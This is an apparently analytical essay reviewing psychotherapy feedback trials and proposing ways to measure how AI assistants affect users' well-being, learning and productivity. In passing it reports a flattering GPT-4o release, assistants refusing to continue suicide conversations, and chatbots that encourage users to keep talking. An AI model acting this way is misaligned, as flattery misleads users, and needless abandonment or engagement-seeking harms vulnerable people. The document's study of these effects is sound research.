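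A patient who discusses the same few questions with her therapist every week may come to answer them differently without feeling any different. She may want to please the therapist, or she may have learned to watch for small improvements in those areas. The risk is greatest with PCOMS, because patients usually fill in the form with the therapist in the room. In studies of PCOMS that used several questionnaires, the effect was 0.35 on the Outcome Rating Scale and 0.15 on the others. This comparison is fairly convincing because both figures come from the same trials. De Jong and colleagues point out that the scale may be more sensitive to real change, and that cannot be ruled out. Even so, 0.15 is the better estimate to rely on for how much feedback helps.

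### When therapists do not use the feedback

Many patients in the feedback groups of these trials had therapists who ignored the feedback. *Understanding the differential impact of outcome monitoring* (de Jong, van Sluis and colleagues, 2012) found that only about half of the therapists in a Dutch trial with 413 patients actively used the reports, and that feedback helped only those therapists' patients. The effect also depended on how committed therapists were to using feedback and how confident they were in their own abilities.

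This suggests that the true effect of feedback is larger than 0.15 when therapists use it. But therapists chose whether to use the reports, so the comparison was not randomised. Those who used them may have been more conscientious in other ways, and their patients might have done better even without the feedback.

Leonard Bickman and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two American clinics in their 2016 trial of feedback with 257 young people. Feedback had no effect at the clinic where staff never got the system working as planned. In an earlier trial by the same group, a third of the clinicians never opened a report. Other researchers read clinicians' notes about their use of feedback and found that they had used it in about one session in five, mostly for a quick look at current symptoms. De Jong and colleagues list the usual reasons for low use in their 2024 review: the forms take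 time, nobody explains who should do what, the measures seem too simple for complicated patients, and therapists worry that managers will use the scores to judge them.

Feedback may work better when therapists are enthusiastic about it, but the evidence is mixed. One Norwegian trial in the Cochrane review had clearly positive results, but only a quarter of the therapists at its clinics had agreed to take part, and three quarters of the patients attended the clinic where the project leader worked. Kendrick and colleagues suspect that the therapists who took part were unusually keen on monitoring. Across the studies in the 2021 meta-analysis, however, therapists who volunteered got no better results from feedback than therapists who had to take part (effect sizes of 0.14 and 0.17).

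Bovendeerd, De Jong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the effect of psychotherapy through systematic client feedback*, set out to avoid most of these problems. They had no stake in PCOMS, trained the therapists for a day and a half, and measured outcomes with the OQ-45, which was separate from the feedback forms. The trial included 1,733 patients at four Dutch centres that offered brief therapy. The researchers randomly chose two of the centres to add PCOMS. After a year, the average improvement estimated by their statistical model was 24.9 points with PCOMS and 19.6 without it. The 5.25-point difference corresponds to an effect size of about 0.25, and three quarters of the difference appeared in the first three months. Patients' satisfaction, the dropout rate, the cost and the length of treatment did not differ significantly.

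The trial is weaker evidence than it appears because few patients received the feedback. Only 26% of the patients who could have completed the PCOMS forms in at least three sessions did so. The figure was 53% at one centre and 5% at the other. The second centre's figure was low because three of its eight therapists went on long-term sick leave while referrals rose, and the remaining staff struggled to provide the therapy itself.

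If only that 26% had benefited, each would have had to gain about 20 extra points, as much as the average patient at the other centres gained from the entire treatment. Some of the remaining patients filled in the forms once or twice, and the training may have changed how therapists talked to all their patients. But when Bovendeerd and colleagues limited the feedback group to patients who had used the forms at least three times, the benefit rose only from 5.25 to 5.54 points. The forms probably don't account for the whole difference. The trial randomised only four centres, and although their results had been similar the year before, the two pairs may have differed in other ways during the trial.

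### A gap between the score and the standard

The usual explanation of why feedback should help comes from feedback intervention theory, a general theory of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi proposed in 1996. Under this theory, a therapist compares the patient's score with a standard, such as the expected curve, and notices a gap. The gap motivates her to change the treatment, and the change helps the patient.

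The theory makes predictions that the trials can check. Feedback should do most for patients who are not on track, because for the others there is no gap. A system that shows an expected curve should work better than one that shows only raw scores, since a therapist can more easily see a gap when the standard is in front of her. Support tools should add something more, because they help her choose what to change. Immediate feedback should work better than feedback that arrives a week late. The average effects in the 2021 meta-analysis bear on the first three of these:

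| Studies using | All patients | Patients not on track |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected curve | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Expected curve and support tools | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| OQ system | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| PCOMS | 0.24 | 0.08 |

As the theory predicts, feedback from the OQ system has a larger effect for patients who are not on track, and the effect grows as therapists get more help. However, the evidence on support tools comes from only six studies, and the tools have been used only with the OQ system, so nobody can separate their benefit from the system's. The timing results fit the theory less well, because delayed feedback helped patients who were not on track as much as immediate feedback did.

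The overall averages are harder to reconcile with the idea that feedback helps only patients who go off track. If a third of patients go off track and feedback helps them by 0.17, the average over all patients would be about 0.06. The actual average of 0.15 implies that patients who were doing well gained nearly as much as those who were not. This calculation is rough because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies, but the discrepancy is large.

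PCOMS seems to help patients who were already on track the most, so it presumably works in some way other than warning therapists about patients who are off track. The most popular suggestion is that filling in and discussing the forms together improves the conversation. In a Norwegian trial of PCOMS, patients' relationships with their therapists improved more over the first two months when they used the forms, and patients whose relationships improved tended to have better outcomes. In another study, therapists who received feedback were sooner to discuss the topics their patients considered important. The pattern may also be partly due to the Outcome Rating Scale, which shows larger effects than other questionnaires in the same trials.

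Some researchers have tested single steps of the theory. In a Dutch trial with 347 patients, therapists estimated at the first, fifth and tenth sessions how likely each patient was to improve. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic each time, and those who saw only scores were equally optimistic. Those who also had warnings and support tools had lowered their expectations by the tenth session, and their patients did better than the patients of therapists without feedback. So warnings can correct a therapist's optimism, as the theory's second step requires. But patients also improved when their therapists saw only scores and did not change their expectations, which suggests that this correction is not essential.

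A British trial with 2,233 patients came closest to isolating the effect of warning therapists about patients at risk. Only one group of therapists could see the warnings, and patients who were not on track did better in that group. But those therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with their supervisors, so the warnings were not the only difference between the groups. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (2026) lists the chance to discuss feedback with a knowledgeable supervisor among the conditions for the feedback's success.

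The last step, from a change in treatment to a better outcome, has the least evidence. Only two of Kendrick's 17 trials recorded whether feedback changed patients' medication, and neither found a difference. Miller and colleagues argue that measurement gets too much attention and that a tool's value depends on the therapist who uses it. But improving the therapist may not be enough either. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025) draws on a German trial that gave trainee therapists feedback on their own skills instead of their patients' progress. Independent raters judged that the trainees became more competent, but their patients' depression did not improve more than in the group without this feedback.

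### Warnings without a remedy

Feedback has helped the most severely ill patients least. The average effect was 0.21 in studies of mild problems, 0.15 in studies of moderate ones, and 0.06 in hospital wards and emergency services, where it could not be distinguished from zero. The meta-analysis excluded studies limited to people with severe mental illness.

One of the better tests in this group was at a Dutch centre for psychiatric emergencies, where Van Oenen and colleagues randomly assigned 370 patients to treatment with or without PCOMS. They trained the therapists, checked whether they used the forms, and also measured outcomes with two other questionnaires. Bovendeerd and colleagues cite this trial as an example of a small negative effect. A randomised trial of PCOMS at a Norwegian mental health hospital, which also used a separate questionnaire, found no effect on symptoms after six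 or twelve months.

In Chile, Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano randomly assigned 547 outpatients to one of four kinds of feedback or to none. The therapists saw scores after every session but had no training in how to respond to them. Feedback had no overall benefit and may have harmed patients with severe mood disorders. In a 2024 review, de Jong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that bad news can demoralise someone who has no instructions for dealing with it. They conclude that feedback may be the wrong choice for people with severe mental disorders or personality disorders.

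This explanation fits the results: raw scores had almost no effect on patients who were not on track, and the effect was much larger when therapists had support tools. It is still an interpretation, because no trial in either review randomly assigned therapists to receive the same warnings with or without a remedy and compared both groups with no feedback. Anyone planning to send alarms about an AI assistant's users would have to decide who receives them and what that person can do in response.

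*Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (Schiepek and Wackernagel, 2026) describes a trial now under way that gives feedback without comparing patients with an expected curve. The researchers avoid that comparison because they regard therapy as an irregular process in which a turbulent period may come just before an improvement. Patients rate themselves every day on a phone, partly using questions written for them, and discuss the resulting charts with their therapist at least every second session. Each therapist treats some patients with this feedback and some without it, which separates the effect of the feedback from that of the therapist. The researchers plan to enrol 100 patients, had enrolled 22 when they published the plan, and expect results in 2027. With 50 patients in each group, the trial will probably detect only an effect size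 of about 0.56 or more, nearly four times the average in the trials so far.

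## Who would act on outcome data about an AI assistant

In the therapy trials, feedback reached a therapist who was already treating the patient, and even then the average effect size was only about 0.15. With a general assistant, there is usually no agreed problem to work on, no baseline score, no final session, and nobody whose job is to respond to the feedback.

A company could supply some of these. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson argues that the choice of measure should start from what the treatment is meant to change. Someone who wants relief from anxiety needs a symptom questionnaire, while someone who wants to get on better with a partner needs a measure of the relationship. An assistant could ask its users what they want. A person who is learning Spanish or trying to drink less would have an answer, but many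 others would not. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that a user's aims shift over months as her life changes, while most training and evaluation methods for language models assume that preferences stay fixed.

Before-and-after measurement is easier with new users than with existing ones. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme, counts patients as recovered if they start treatment with at least 10 points out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, or at least 8 out of 21 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, and finish below both thresholds. A company could give new users these questionnaires when they sign up and every three months afterwards. The end date would be arbitrary but usable. If someone has already used an assistant every day for three years, it is too late to collect a score from before they started. The company can still measure them before and after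 a later change, such as a new model, but that comparison covers only the change.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of a person to act on the data. At the OQ-45's rate of about 9% every three weeks, ordinary ups and downs alone would set off 90 million alarms among a billion users. If each alarm took five minutes to read, the company would need about 60,000 full-time staff just to read them. Those staff could not simply refer people to a therapist either. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

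### AI tools used as treatment

Some AI tools have most of what a general assistant lacks, because people use them to treat a specific problem. Jacobson's group built one, Therabot, by fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for the next four.

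The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot therefore accounted for about 3.5 points of the improvement. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but that figure includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. People on the waiting list improved about half as much as Therabot users.

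The trial also had trained staff who checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate, or about once for every thousand messages participants wrote. At the same rate per participant, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with supervision, and the researchers warn that without supervision such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

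Levenson remarks that trials comparing a treatment with a waiting list almost always find that something is better than nothing. That comparison is fair for a person who would otherwise get no treatment, but she could also read a self-help book. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with a total of 1,301 participants. Some of the trials compared chatbots with books or ordinary care. Chatbots reduced depression by $d = 0.40$ (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62) and had no significant effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from a prepared set, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems. The Therabot trial was not among the ten.

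Limbic Care, a phone app from the London company Limbic, takes patients through therapy exercises in conversation. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) followed 244 patients in online group therapy at five NHS Talking Therapies services. Therapists offered all of them the app for use between sessions. The 150 who accepted it had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets, and a dropout rate 23 points lower.

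The patients chose whether to use the app, though, and people who install an app for their therapy homework may also be more inclined to attend sessions. By the sixth week, only 29 of the 150 were still using the app's materials. For *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) therefore randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook with the same exercises. None of them was in therapy.

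| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

The app held people's attention nearly four times as long as the workbook but did not reduce their symptoms any more. The trial had a 90% chance of detecting a difference like the one the researchers had seen between NHS patients who chose the app and those who did not. Much of the app's apparent benefit in the NHS therefore probably came from differences in who chose it. The app may still help mainly by keeping patients in group therapy, which the Americans did not have. A trial that randomly assigned the app to patients already in therapy could settle this.

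The same company's software looks much better when judged by its responses. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people each talk to a language model, a language model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed therapist. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the models with Limbic's software highest for therapeutic skill. Rollwage and colleagues also found that 52% of the app's most exposed users recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure, but again users' own choices determined which group they were in. Limbic employees led all three studies, and they deserve credit for publishing the one that found no difference in symptoms.

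*Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational agent* (2026) reports a second NHS trial, which tested the chatbot Wysa with patients waiting for therapy in London. Of 2,161 patients screened, 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without. With 46 people left, the trial could reliably have detected only a very large effect.

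The trial closest to everyday use of an assistant is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no chatbot, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by $d = 0.47$ with the therapy chatbot and $d = 0.44$ with ChatGPT. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant effect for either. The trial would probably have missed any difference between the two chatbots smaller than about $d = 0.56$. Still, it suggests that a general assistant can work somewhat like a treatment when people use it on a schedule and for a set purpose. Most people don't use an assistant that way, so any score would have to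 go to someone other than a therapist.

### Telling the user

The simplest recipient is the user herself. Every week, an assistant could show her how many hours she spent with it, or a graph of her answers to a few questions about her mood, and she would decide what to do in response. One chatbot for women around the time of childbirth, included in Yuan and colleagues' review, graphs the moods its users enter.

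Hours of use are easy to count but are a poor measure of how someone is doing, as the Limbic trial showed. Alison Darcy, founder of the chatbot company Woebot Health, explains in the Academy's collection why time is a worse measure for chatbots than for therapists. Four clinic appointments mean about four hours of therapy, while time in an app may be spent on a useful exchange or on idle scrolling. She would rather measure how quickly symptoms improve, so that someone who feels better after a week and leaves counts as a success.

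A mood graph comes closer to a user outcome, but the therapy trials give little reason to expect it to help much. Raw scores barely helped patients who were not on track, even though a therapist saw them. Someone who watches her own mood sink for a month, with no suggestion of what to do, may just stop looking at the graph. Lambert's support tools suggest a better design, in which a falling score prompts questions about the likely cause and then a specific step. She would still have to take that step herself, when she may have little energy for it.

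### Changing the assistant during use

An assistant can also respond to warning signs itself, within seconds. Limbic's software checks each message for signs of a crisis, adjusts the language model's instructions, and checks the reply before the user sees it. If it detects a crisis, it directs the user to emergency support. Software is better suited to this than therapists in one respect, because it can check every message, while some therapists never open their feedback reports.

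Developers of general assistants have begun to test how their models behave as conversations get longer. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test from October 2025 of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published results from multi-turn tests in December 2025, but only as overall figures. Both companies scored the model's replies but did not measure whether a user called a helpline, slept that night or felt better the next day, so a developer that relied on these tests would not learn whether the replies helped.

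Assistants often refuse to continue once a conversation turns to suicide, and this could also do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a psychotherapist walking out. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, although some of them may leave because they are already doing badly. Morrin and colleagues accept that this does not prove any particular refusal rule harmful. They want supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending such conversations and track what happens to the users.

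A text-based alarm will also miss people who don't write about their troubles, and a false alarm may turn an ordinary conversation about a sad novel into a clinical interview. Asking the user would help with both problems. Samira's therapist checked the chart with her, and an assistant could ask a user whether she has been sleeping badly. But if it then worked through the causes with her over several weeks, it would be doing much of a therapist's job and would need the kind of evidence and supervision that Therabot had.

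### Changing the next model

The third possible recipient is the developer, which can change the assistant for everyone. It would receive an average or a rate across many users, such as the share whose loneliness has clearly worsened. The main drawback is delay, since a change in loneliness over three months takes three months to measure, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Publication adds much more delay. McFadyen and colleagues' trial ended in July 2024, and the results appeared in January 2026. A company that analysed its own data could avoid most of that delay, and it can act quickly once it recognises a fault, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. But that fault was visible in the model's replies, where slow harm to users would not show up.

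If the result arrives in time and shows that loneliness has risen, the developer still has to work out which behaviour caused it and who will fix it. Hospitals face a similar problem when they monitor language models. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn that a hospital needs to do more than detect a decline in performance, and should decide in advance who is accountable for finding the cause. They note that the remedy may be a clearer instruction to the model, a better interface or staff training rather than a new model.

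They also give an invented example of how pooling data can help. Three hospital tools that summarise records each leave out information too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the errors makes it clear that the model fails when the records are too long, so the hospital can shorten what it feeds in. A developer could pool weak signals about users in the same way, but the cause would be harder to find. Staff can check a faulty summary against the record, but loneliness has many causes outside the conversation. The developer would need to vary one behaviour at a time, such as how readily the assistant agrees, and compare the users of each version.

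A company might also find a harmful effect and do nothing, especially if the fix made the product less popular. Hank Greely, a law professor who also contributed to the Academy's collection, doubts that governments will require rigorous studies before AI mental health tools go on sale. As a second-best option, he proposes requiring providers to collect data on how the tools are used and let independent researchers analyse it. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is still working out how to evaluate and regulate the safety of digital mental health technologies, and announced a programme to explore this in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). If a regulator can demand the data, the developer is no longer the only one who can decide to act on it.

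### Small effects on a billion people

The case for sending outcome data to developers depends largely on scale. Suppose an assistant makes its users lonelier by $d = 0.02$, less than a seventh of the average effect of feedback in therapy. A randomly chosen user would then be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user 50.6% of the time, a difference nobody would notice in their own life. But if loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people score above some limit for severe loneliness, the shift raises that share to about 10.35%. Among a billion users, that means another 3.5 million severely lonely people.

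A randomised trial would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Large AI companies have enough users for that, but few outside researchers do. Without random assignment, a larger sample would not help, because a slight difference in who uses the assistant could easily produce a gap of 0.02 by itself.

One objection is that an average can't guide decisions about a particular person. Greely argues that an AI tool must be safe and effective for individual patients, or at least for groups of similar patients, and that a tool might greatly help one group and be disastrous for another. The same average can also arise in very different ways. An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone became imperceptibly lonelier, or that the assistant seriously affected 2% of users, or 20 million people, who became lonelier by a full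 standard deviation while the rest did not change.

The objection is sound for alarms. An average effect of 0.02 doesn't justify interrupting any particular user, and even if 2% of users had been harmed, the company could not tell them apart from the many whose lives had got worse for other reasons. The objection is weaker against changes to the product. A developer has to choose some default behaviour for everyone, and if two versions are equally useful, it should prefer the one that leaves fewer people lonely. To see who is harmed, it would also have to count how many users got much worse under each version, separately for groups such as teenagers or people with a history of depression.

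## Choosing what to measure in users

Before a developer can count how many users got worse, it has to decide what "worse" means and how to measure it. It could ask users how they are, test what they can do without the assistant, look at records of what they do elsewhere, or have a language model estimate their state from their messages. These methods can give opposite results for the same people.

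### Questionnaires

Loneliness is a feeling, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. The 1996 version of Daniel Russell's UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often a person lacks companionship. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. Mitchell and colleagues also list newer questionnaires about chatbots that cover compulsive use, emotional attachment and dependence.

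People are less reliable when asked what an assistant has done for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an American non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

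The trial does not show that all self-report is worthless, because the programmers also recorded the task times themselves. They could say how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task. A survey that asks "Has the assistant made you less lonely?" can lead to the same mistake. It is safer to ask people how lonely they have felt this week and have researchers make the comparison.

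The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and newer tools have probably turned it into a speed-up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The second trial can't show whether programmers still overestimate their gains, because it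 produced no reliable measure of the actual gains.

The wording of a question can also change the answer a lot. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both answers could be true, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a day, even though her project hardly needs one. But two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same figure and did not. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

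Asking about the present has a different weakness, because people change how they use a scale over time. Psychologists call this response shift. In 1999, the quality-of-life researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms of it. People may change their standard for a given answer, change their minds about which parts of life matter, or come to understand the concept differently.

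A user's answer to a question about companionship can change even if her friendships don't. For example, a woman might say she "sometimes" lacks companionship before she starts using a chatbot that replies at three in the morning. Six months later, she might answer "often" because she now expects company at any hour, including when her friends are asleep, or "rarely" because she counts the chatbot as company. If she answers "rarely", she may really feel better, so it would be wrong to dismiss the change as an error. A researcher who also wants to know about her friendships has to ask about them separately.

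One check for response shift, a change in the standard people use to rate themselves, is to ask them at the end of a study to rate how they were at the start. Suppose a man scores 40 for loneliness in January and 46 in June, but in June he rates his January self at 47. By his present standard, he has become slightly less lonely. But the check relies on his memory, and he may remember January as worse than it was because he likes to think he has made progress. A comparison group corrects for response shift only if the shift is equally common in both groups, which is doubtful when the assistant may be causing it.

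Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that excitement about a new tool, or belief in it, can distort people's first impressions before their views settle. A questionnaire given after one week may mostly measure that excitement.

### Working without the assistant

A test can show whether people have gained or lost a skill, whatever they believe about their own ability. The best-known example is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), which reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school.

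The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a chat program much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of it. Both programs used GPT-4. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not the answer.

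An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of pupils without AI and the estimated effect of each program. Together they imply these scores out of 100:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chat program | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with pupils without AI, those using the ordinary program did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on the exam (5.4 points, an effect size of about 0.2). Those using the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both programs taught pupils a great deal.

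Asking the pupils would not have corrected that mistake. Those with the ordinary program did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

When the researchers sent GPT-4 the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it got the maths right only 51% of the time. Yet its mistakes do not seem to explain the pupils' lower exam scores. On problems where it made more logical errors, its most common kind, pupils did much worse in practice but not significantly worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that pupils used the program as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model would raise practice scores further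 without solving that problem.

Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so it measured what they had learned that day, not how much of it they would remember by the summer. Other evidence on learning is mixed. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as adding to the evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking that produces learning. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI did not differ significantly with the kind of test or the length of the study. Some gains may remain when students no longer have the AI.

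A test without the assistant can also measure a skill the user does not need. Few people are worse off for having forgotten long division. But someone learning Spanish wants to speak it unaided, and a programmer who can no longer read code cannot check what an assistant writes for her.

Tests that require people to work without AI are also getting harder to run, as METR found when programmers refused to do so. METR has since tried comparing two models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A developer can use this design to learn whether a new model helps people more than an old one, but would need a different test to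 learn whether either model has weakened their skills.

### Records from outside the product

Many outcomes can be measured without asking users, from records such as payslips, exam results and published work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 programmers and made a non-randomised comparison between each one who adopted a tool and a similarly active programmer from a year earlier.

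They looked at each stage of the work, from lines of code to finished releases. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes before they become part of the project. These are the estimated totals for programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from programs that suggest the next line to agents that work on their own:

| Measure | Compared with no AI |
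|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. These figures slightly overstate the gap because they don't cover the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, since these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

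Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, the output of one stage is combined with human effort at the next. A simplified version with equal weights looks like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort on review and release, and $Y$ is finished software. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily code and human effort can replace each other, with 0 meaning not at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes $\rho = -3$. If all three quantities start at 1 and only the amount of code doubles, output rises to $(0.5 \times 2^{-3} + 0.5)^{-1/3} \approx 1.21$. With unlimited code it would reach $0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$. So a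 company could make an assistant write far more code and only modestly increase how much software its users finish.

An increase in software releases may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces, most of which had a clear rise in new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The researchers cannot tell which, and they have no data on software that companies build for their own use.

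Records from outside the product are hard to fake and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they rarely show why something changed. A phone could count how often a user calls her sister. If the calls stop, the two may have quarrelled, or the sister may have moved in. The less directly the assistant affects an outcome, the more that outcome depends on other people and on luck, so researchers need more users to detect an effect.

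### Estimating a person's state from messages

Mitchell and colleagues hope for software that estimates a person's score on a psychological questionnaire from the person's writing, but they warn that it can lack construct validity and content validity if it is poorly checked. Researchers have begun to build such software.

Construct validity means that a score reflects what it is named after. A program that estimates depression from users' messages might learn that people who write about insomnia and unpaid bills tend to have high depression scores, and then rate a nurse as depressed because she asks about her patients' insomnia. Content validity means that a measure covers all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. The PHQ-9 covers sleep, appetite and concentration, among other things, but the program would still score someone who uses an assistant only for spreadsheets and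 may never mention any of them.

Researchers can check such a program by giving the same people a questionnaire. Suppose its estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with people's actual OQ-45 scores. The typical error would then be

$$SD\,\sqrt{1 - r^2} = 24.8 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 20 \text{ points}$$

using the standard deviation of Lambert's outpatients. That is more than the 14 points that count as a reliable change in one person. The program might still be useful for averages over many users, provided its errors do not differ between the groups a company wants to compare.

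What people write to an assistant depends partly on what it has just written to them. If a new version asks more questions about feelings, users will probably write more about their sadness, and a program that estimates mood from their messages may rate them as sadder. A version that always changes the subject would appear to improve their mood. A questionnaire that users fill in outside the conversation is less affected by this problem.

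The well-being benchmark ImpactBench also uses a language model to read conversations, but its users are simulated, so it measures only the assistant's behaviour. Its categories can suggest otherwise, because MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls them "human outcomes". They are grouped into psychological, physical and social domains and divided into 14 narrower areas, such as physical health and social relationships. The researchers test each criterion in three situations, each with a simulated teenager and a simulated adult. A one-page "AI Nutrition Label" grades each model on the harms it avoids and the benefits it promotes. The ten models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 16.3%. In tests of emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging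 users to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. The simulated users deliberately push the assistant towards a fault, so these results are not estimates of how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

The Turkish experiment suggests how far such scores could be trusted. A benchmark that penalises assistants for doing a student's work would presumably have scored the tutoring version higher than the ordinary chat program, and the exam results support that ranking. But a good grade for "learning", taken at face value, would have implied that pupils with the tutoring version would learn more than pupils with no AI, and they did not. The benchmark could help a developer choose which versions to test on real people.

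### Who decides what counts as doing well

All these methods require someone to choose the outcome, and people disagree about what makes a life go well. Some well-being questionnaires measure satisfaction and enjoyment, while others measure personal growth and purpose. A student who lets an assistant write her essays may be happier and learn less. A company that decides which of these matters more is making a judgement about how she should live. Critics can reasonably say that the company should not make that judgement, particularly if it uses the result to change how the assistant treats her. Some people also prefer solitude and would not want an assistant to steer them towards a social club.

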